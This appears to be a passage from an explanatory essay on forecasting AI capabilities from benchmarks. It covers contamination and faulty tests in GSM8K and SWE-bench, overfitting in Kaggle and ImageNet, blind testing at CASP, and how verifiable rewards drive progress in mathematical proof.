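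The strongest models lost almost nothing. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The Llama 3 results also support this explanation, since the two small models lost 5.4 and 6.2 points and the two large ones lost 1.1 and 1.4.

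Direct leakage doesn't explain all the drops. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to lose more on the new test, but the relation was loose. One of the largest drops came from a model that assigned the text a fairly low probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its synthetic training data had passed on information about the solutions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K items in their training data but scored almost as well on the new test.

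A forecast based on GSM8K would thus have been up to eight points too high for weak models and about right for strong ones. It would also have understated progress. From Phi-2 to GPT-4o, scores rose 36.5 points on GSM8K (56.6% to 93.1%) but 42.5 points on the new test (50.4% to 92.9%).

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each item pairs a real problem report, called an issue, from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change a programmer made to resolve it. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the change, and must write its own fix. An automatic grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, showing that the fix hasn't broken anything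 else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The programmers who wrote these tests were checking their own fixes and didn't consider every other way to solve the problem, so some correct solutions fail. In 2024, OpenAI was concerned that the benchmark underestimated models for this reason. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 items and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the items caused the slowdown. The company selected 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the items. In 35.5% of the 138,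 the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

An item from the project Pylint has the first kind of fault. The task is to make a diagram tool use the type hints in Python code. The programmer who fixed the original issue wrote a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the name isn't in the task description. A model's solution that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the grader checks whether the diagrams are right.

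### How high could a score go?

About 82 items were faulty (59.4% of 138). A solver that failed only those would pass 418 of 500 items, or about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, corresponds to about 404 items, 14 fewer. To reach the 88% that forecasters had expected for the end of 2025, a model would have had to pass at least 22 of the faulty items.

A model may exceed this ceiling by guessing or remembering what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Suppose a model that scored 80.9% also passed 31 faulty items. It would have solved about 373 of the 418 sound items, or 89%, compared with 97% if it had passed no faulty items. The same score could therefore come from a model that has nearly exhausted the sound items or from one that still fails one in nine.

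Epoch AI doubted that flawed items explain the stall because it relied on an estimate that 5% to 10% of items are flawed, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. Brand and Denain made that estimate by checking 40 of 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved. They found 14 invalid and extended that rate to the other hard items. OpenAI's count implies that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

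The two groups must have judged items differently. OpenAI's sample included items that o3 sometimes solved, so it should have had a smaller share of faulty items than a sample that every system had failed. Instead, the share was 59% in OpenAI's sample and 35% in the other, even though Brand and Denain describe their own standard as very strict. OpenAI had more reviewers and examined more items, which is a reason to prefer its figure. But according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual items, so nobody outside the company can compare them. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed" but still gives the old estimate.

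### How much of the score was memory?

OpenAI also tested for contamination by giving GPT-5 the answers to each item and 15 turns to draw them out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models recalled original fixes or problem descriptions for some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the key change in one fix from the item's ID alone. An AI judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away too much. OpenAI doesn't report how many items each model could recall.

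Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar probe in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* and did count the cases. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and noted any details it supplied too early. Every model tested did this on more than 65% of the items, though some of the details were only file or function names, which a model familiar with the project might guess. On more than 18% of the items, models recalled specific parts of the fix or the tests.

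Chen and colleagues then built a version of SWE-bench Verified that keeps the same bugs but makes them harder to recognize. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the code near each bug without changing its behavior.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
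| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage, so Gemini's drop on the full set is probably smaller.

Most of the drop came from the new names, which alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue made almost no difference. But good names also help a programmer who has never seen the code, so the disguise may simply have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 items from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.3% with and without the disguise, which fits their view that the drop on the older items came from lost familiarity. This evidence is weak because 17.3% is only 19 items. If the score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four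 or five fewer items, and chance could hide a drop that small.

Another comparison from 2026 gave larger drops. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper reports no check that the changed tasks are equally hard for someone new to both versions, so the drops may overstate the effect of exposure.

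In all these comparisons, the models kept about three-quarters or more of their original score. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure and no longer show meaningful improvement in real software development. Both findings can be true, because a model can earn most of its score through skill even if its latest few points come mostly from memory. However, OpenAI did not report a measurement of how much exposure contributed to those points.

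Whether familiarity counts as an error also depends on the task being forecast. A model that knows Django's code by heart is more useful to someone who works on Django. But its score on Django tasks would be misleading in a forecast about a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had designed to reduce contamination. Its public tasks come from projects with strict copyleft licences, and others come from private commercial code. When OpenAI probed it for leakage, it found some, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

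The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

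Some of these faults raise scores. Low-coverage tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Even tests without such gaps can miss things that matter to a project. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

If every task with a different main fault had been impossible, no model could have scored above 75.3% by the engineers' count. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed at least 37 of those tasks. They may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI added a warning about evidence of memorization to GPT-5.5's score on this benchmark when it launched the model in April 2026.

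SWE-bench Pro has since been revised. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a 51-task subset of it. Scale AI excluded ambiguous tasks, then chose ones that at least two of five reference model families had failed. Choosing tasks that models had failed will by itself lower scores, so a forecaster can't treat scores on the subset as a continuation of the old trend.

### The effect on levels, trends and rankings

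To combine the effects of strict and low-coverage tests, let k again be the share of tasks that a system can really solve, s the share with tests so strict that it always fails, and w the share with tests so weak that it always passes. The score is then

S = (1 − s − w)k + w,

and the error is S − k = w(1 − k) − sk.

Suppose strict tests reject 20% of correct solutions (s) and weak tests accept 10% of wrong ones (w). A system that can solve 20% of the tasks will then score 24%, while one that can solve 90% will score 73%. The error changes from positive to negative as systems improve, because they produce fewer wrong solutions for weak tests to accept and more correct ones for strict tests to reject. The measured gain is always smaller than the real one, and in this example a real gain of 70 points appears as 49.

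Leaked answers raise a model's score, and they create false progress when exposure grows from one model to the next. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be such a case. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with hidden tests, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for cases where a model stated a rule that appears only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3 did so on one of 63 tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro on nine. If such knowledge let the newer model pass eight more tasks, its score would rise by 13 points without any gain in skill. The true effect may be much smaller, because an AI judge counted the cases and a model can sometimes guess a rule. For example, on a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the newer model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, but any trained musician knows roughly what those ranges are.

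Leakage helps a model more when the tests are strict. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass the Pylint item, while a model that programs better but hasn't memorized the name probably can't. Once the leading models have solved most of the sound items, the remaining differences between their scores may depend largely on which ones were trained on the answers.

Rankings are reliable only if models from different developers had similar exposure to leaked answers, and the four pretrained models did not. ERNIE had the highest average over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. The other three averages fell by 1.3 to 5.0 points, to between 75.0% and 78.6%. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked items without seeing them. On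 HumanEval, it reduces ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a fair estimate of the model's programming ability. Without the leaks, ERNIE could have ranked anywhere from first to last among the four, so the original ranking is no basis for forecasting performance on new tasks.

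## Do blind and newly written tests give better forecasts than fixed public ones?

A blind test avoids the problem of leaked answers because neither the developers nor their models could have known the answers when they made their predictions. Newly written items do the same if nobody publishes them before the models take the test. Both also guard against adaptive overfitting, a slower problem in which developers fit their models to a fixed test, without seeing any answers, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Adaptive overfitting violates the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions for trusting a score, that the test items are independent of the model.

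### Choosing the best of many equal models

Suppose a team builds 100 versions of a model, each of which would get 70% of all possible items right. On a test with 1,000 items, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. The best of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if the team picks the version with the best score, it can expect to report 73.6%. On new items, that version would score about 70%. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of versions and items.

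| Items in the test | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 81% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
| 10,000 | 70.7% | 71.1% | 71.5% |

The size of the test matters much more than the number of attempts. The calculation assumes the versions make unrelated mistakes, but real models often fail on the same items, which leaves less room for luck. If the results of every pair of versions had a correlation of 0.75, the gain would be half as large. However, a team that keeps building on its luckiest version can overfit more than one that chooses only once.

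Keeping the answers secret doesn't prevent this if developers can submit as often as they like and see their score each time. They need a test they haven't used to make any choices.

### How much overfitting happens in practice?

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public score throughout the competition, but they see their private score, which decides the winner, only at the end. If they have overfitted to the public part, their private scores will be lower than their public ones.

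Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared scores on the public and private parts of the test data in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 29 of them, the average difference was within about two points and as likely to favor one part as the other. The other five had obvious defects. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The remaining three had public or private parts with between 90 and 209 items.

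Overfitting should be worst among the leading entries, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% separately. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew more than 24,000 submissions, the best entries did about one point worse on the private part. In most of the largest competitions, large gaps between the public and private scores were more common than chance would predict, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to change the general picture of which entries were good. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, but they call for broader evidence before anyone treats that as a rule.

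A small effect can still change the order of closely matched competitors. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The winner's lead, however, was large enough to hold when researchers repeatedly resampled the test data.

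In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals a new score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best, which gives competitors less information to overfit to. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, which suggests that ordinary competitors weren't making much use of the extra information a standard leaderboard reveals.

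These competitions isolate the effect of repeated use, because competitors never saw the answers and both parts of the test came from the same data. They therefore provide little evidence about public benchmarks whose answers are on the internet, or about models later used on different data.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet was a more worrying case, since researchers had used the same test images to choose between models for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this had inflated the scores by building ImageNet-V2, the new version described earlier. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. Ordinary accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the best model's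 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The order of the models barely changed. The model that had ranked first came third, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, the network that had started the boom in deep learning in 2012, stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. A model with 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%. A gain of ten points on the old test therefore became a gain of 11 on the new one.

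Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance could not explain it, because a test of 10,000 images has a 95% margin of error of at most one point. Adaptive overfitting would probably have hurt later models most, since their developers had more opportunity to tune them to the test, but later models lost slightly less. The remaining explanation was that the new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points.

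Their further experiments support the third explanation. They made three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels, and varied only how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. When average agreement was 73%, matching the original test, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower with 85% agreement and 2.1 points higher with 93%. A seemingly minor choice about which photographs to keep moved the score by about 14 points.

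Even the matched version was harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the workers' judgments. With only about ten workers rating each photograph, a poor photograph sometimes gets a high rating by luck. The candidate pool contained more poor photographs than ImageNet did, so a high rating there was more likely to be due to luck. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured agreement and corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

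Forecasters who had worried about overfitting would therefore have blamed the wrong cause. Keeping the original test images secret would probably have changed the scores very little, and a newly built test introduced its own error in the overall level of scores. New items protect against leaks, as GSM1k's did for school maths, but their difficulty depends on how people choose them.

### Why rankings often carry over

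In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether the straight line also appears when models are tested on more unusual data. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it is later used on. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. R² in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar data that a straight line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

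| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tiny pictures of ten kinds of object | A rebuilt version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | The worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

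Miller and colleagues fitted these lines after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, where each point is harder to gain. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data usually moved it along the line rather than off it.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Each AI system has a single level of skill s, and the items in a test vary in difficulty around an average μ with a standard deviation of σ. A system's accuracy is then

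Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose that σ is 1 on both of two tests, while average difficulty is 0 on the old one and 0.5 on the new one. A system with a skill of 1 scores 76% and 64%, and one with a skill of 2 scores 92% and 86%. The harder test lowers both scores without changing the order, and the stronger system loses less. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it makes clear what a stable ranking needs: the same kind of skill has to matter on both tests.

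That condition fails in some of Miller and colleagues' data. In one task, models looked for breast cancer in tissue images from several hospitals, which stained and photographed their samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove this spread, but training on artificially altered images reduced it considerably. Results also didn't follow the line for some kinds of added image noise and for one version of the wildlife data.

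Models with higher scores on familiar cases can even do worse on unfamiliar ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this in real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Researchers who keep only the models with the best familiar scores will miss it, because they discard the models that would have revealed it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal. The pneumonia networks that learned to recognise the hospital had a similar problem, since a stronger shortcut raised their scores at the hospitals that supplied their training data and lowered them elsewhere.

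Rankings also become less informative near a benchmark's ceiling. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores under the original ImageNet labels with their scores under improved ones. The two scores rose together linearly among the weaker half of the models but were less closely related among the better ones. Several models already agreed with the improved labels more often than the original labels did, so the original test was marking some of their correct answers wrong.

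### Hardt's case for rankings, and where it stops

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who helped write several of these studies, generalizes from such findings in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt points out that the field made real progress even though researchers published their test sets, against statistical advice to keep them secret. Hardt's explanation is that model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. Hardt therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

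The essay's most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material built to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in other ways. When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence about which training methods are better, but weaker evidence about finished models, because every design was trained on the new data before the test.

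Language models rarely prepare for a test on equal terms, because their developers train them on different and often secret collections of text. One model may have practiced a type of problem far more than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who beats a better one by cramming for the exam. In Recht and colleagues' simple model, each system now has a different skill for each test, so the ranking on one test may not hold on another.

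A model trained on many exam-style questions has an advantage on new questions of the same type, even if the exam is completely blind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from contamination, because the developer has done nothing wrong and need not have seen any of the actual questions. Such training can still distort comparisons between models and claims that an ability emerges at a certain model size.

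Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give every model the same practice by training it on the same examples of a task before testing it. This brings the rankings from different benchmarks closer together. They say the method measures what a model can achieve after adaptation, and they still recommend ordinary testing for models that people will use without further training. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the forecast is about adapted or unadapted models. The method also requires permission to train the model, which outsiders don't always have.

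When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. If those are the only models, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt's essay reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which introduces an interview about Hardt's book on the subject, summarizes his view of benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable.

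### CASP and the success of AlphaFold 2

A blind test in biology produced one of the clearest successes in AI forecasting. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and researchers spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested their methods every two years. Laboratories send the organisers details of structures they have not yet published or are still working out. Entrants typically have three weeks to predict each structure from its sequence, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 research groups in 15 countries offered 103 structures for CASP16, the 2024 round.

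The main score, GDT_TS, measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. A program lays one structure over the other and calculates the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% would score 89.5.

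At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, in the range of experimental structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that it usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the next-best predictions scored below 60. The assessors at first knew the entrant only as group 427, and one remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Cheating or leakage would have been hard to rule out on a public test, but at CASP14 there were no published structures to copy.

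The choice of proteins made the result even more convincing. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, CASP's targets are on average harder than a randomly chosen new structure, so a forecast of accuracy on ordinary proteins based on CASP scores would, if anything, have been too low.

The forecast held for single protein chains. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one entry had the right overall fold for every unit assessed. Most groups now used AlphaFold 2, and nearly half used its successor, AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind had released as a web service at the start of the round. AlphaFold 3 gave better results, but overall progress since the 2022 round was slight because little room for improvement remained.

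On most of these proteins, nearly all groups did well, with very little difference between them, so even a test with new items every two years can become saturated. Secrecy doesn't seem to prevent saturation either. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that the top five models were hard to tell apart on 29 of them. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but there is no obvious reason why secrecy would stop models from getting better at the task.

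### What a blind test can't certify

A blind test shows how well a system does on the kind of item in the test, but not whether it can do a related task, even one that looks similar to an outsider. AlphaFold 2 succeeded at predicting the shapes of single proteins, but much of biology and medicine depends on how proteins move, join together and bind other molecules.

Predicting the structure of protein complexes, which are several proteins joined together, was still an unsolved problem in 2024. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, was even harder to predict. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* reports that the best predictions captured the rough shape of many single RNA molecules but rarely the shape of several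 joined together.

Shape changes complicated the results even for single proteins. Yuan and colleagues describe a fragment of a bird virus's protein that apparently folds differently when the rest of the chain is missing. Most entries predicted the shape it would have had in the complete protein. In another protein, many entries predicted a rigid spiral in place of a flexible loop. The assessors suspect that the protein may also take the predicted shape, in which case comparing entries with a single experimental structure would count a correct answer as an error.

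Drug discovery requires predicting where a small molecule will sit in a protein, a task called docking. AlphaFold 2 didn't attempt this. Other researchers' neural networks for docking at first looked better than they were, on a metric that measured only the distance from the right position. In 2023 Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane released PoseBusters, a set of checks for physically impossible results such as overlapping atoms or distorted bonds. When they applied these checks and used proteins unlike those in the training data, none of the five neural networks they tested beat the established docking programs.

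By CASP16, docking had improved considerably. In *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) assessed predictions for 229 combinations of a protein and a small molecule, nearly all from drug companies' own projects. The best entrants averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a prediction reproduces the contacts between the protein and the molecule. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80, but its result is not strictly a blind prediction, because entrants could not yet use it for this task and the assessors ran it themselves afterwards.

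Some of the items were also less new than the word "blind" suggests. The assessors had to drop five structures from their statistics after learning that these had been in a public database well before the deadline. Most of the others resembled published structures to some degree, with similarity scores between 0.3 and 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Only one had a similarity of zero. The average therefore reflects performance on variations of known drug targets more than on entirely unfamiliar ones.

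Drug developers also need to know how tightly a molecule binds. Entrants ranked molecules by predicted binding strength, and the assessors compared the rankings with experiments using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for a random order. The best score was 0.42. Because of measurement error, even a perfect method would score only about 0.73 on average. Ignoring ties, these scores correspond to ranking 71% and about 87% of pairs in the right order.

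In a second stage, the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures and asked them to predict binding strength again. The predictions didn't improve, so even a perfect score on the structural part of the test would have been little help in forecasting how well these methods could rank drugs. CASP needed a separate test to measure that. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* records that the contest had grown from single proteins to nine broad categories by that year.

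## Why does it matter whether the target task can be checked automatically?

A task is verifiable if someone can check the result easily and reliably, for example with a proof checker. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, whereas judging a legal argument takes an expert's time, and two experts may disagree. CASP's assessors can score a prediction objectively because an experiment has revealed the protein's true shape, but that check takes much more work than running a program's tests.

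A reliable automatic check makes today's score accurate, so the forecaster starts from the right level. It also gives developers a training signal, so models tend to improve quickly once developers start working on the task. A trend line fitted to earlier scores will then be too flat.

### How developers train on a check

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards starts with problems that have a known answer or a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely, and repeats the process with the updated model. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can run a huge number of them.

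One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each success then gets a value of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes attempts with positive values more likely. If all eight fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

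A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If it succeeds once in ten, the chance is 57%. Progress can therefore be very slow while a model almost always fails and much faster once it sometimes succeeds. This makes a score near zero weak evidence about next year's score.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to estimate how hard they are to automate, partly from how difficult it is to get a reward signal. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne had also expected computers to do best where success was easy to measure, but they assumed that programmers would have to write rules for every situation.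 Neural networks made that assumption obsolete. Erdil points out that clear criteria for success still matter, because developers can train models on them.

### From final answers to proofs

Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers, so a program can mark them. By early 2025 the best models did about as well on it as top human contestants. Strong students go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they must write complete proofs. A forecaster might have expected the models to do well there too.

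*Proof or Bluff* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts per model at each problem. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs. Seven of the models earned less than 5% of the points, and only one of their 168 attempts got full marks. The other four models, which the researchers added after the first round of grading, scored between 19% and 30%.

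Some of the mistakes came from habits that do little harm when only the final answer counts. Models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and claimed it always held. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a condition, then gave only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single answer in a marked box. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from reading the solutions and did not compare models trained in different ways.

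A forecast of proof quality based on AIME scores would thus have been far too high. A forecast of slow progress based on the low USAMO scores would then have been too pessimistic. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists independently graded each proof, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Google DeepMind also reached the gold-medal standard (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). A year earlier, its systems had earned 28 points out of 42, a silver-level score (TechRepublic, *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*).

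Petrov and colleagues had suggested that methods such as GRPO might not be enough for rigorous proofs and that models would need substantial advances. OpenAI's announcement supports this diagnosis. It describes long proofs as hard to verify and attributes the result to reinforcement learning that went beyond clear-cut rewards. But the diagnosis gave no indication of how soon the advances would come, and Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that three people did the work in two months.

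The USAMO results included one early sign of faster progress. The original DeepSeek-R1 earned 2.0 points out of 42, and the version from May 2025 earned 12.6. The problems were public by then, so the newer model may have seen solutions, but a sixfold increase should have made forecasters cautious about treating the low scores as a lasting limit. But the jump from spring to July overstates the speed of progress, because it compares public models with unreleased ones that could use much more computing power on each problem.

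Public models caught up within a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper about the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO.

### Open problems in 2026

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was describing AI at the time, and his description would have been a poor forecast for the following year.

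In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a well-known Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes how external mathematicians checked the proof. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, unless every problem in the class NP can be solved efficiently, the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation.

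OpenAI then announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, limits how sharply waves focus at a typical moment, though they may focus very sharply for an instant. People had proved only the two-dimensional case, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, and a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, was ready the next day.

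In November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that the company's models had proved a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at dinner the night before asked whether this would take several more years.

Benchmark scores from that spring gave little warning. In May, GPT-5.5 scored only 17% on ArXivLean, a set of 41 statements from recent research papers that models had to prove in Lean. *Beyond Benchmarks* cautions that these proofs may need thousands of lines and that producing them in one go is a very demanding test. The models also had a limited budget. For the October release, by contrast, OpenAI used an unreleased model and the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to its *Sharing AI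 progress in mathematics*.

A larger budget is especially useful when a reliable check is available. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

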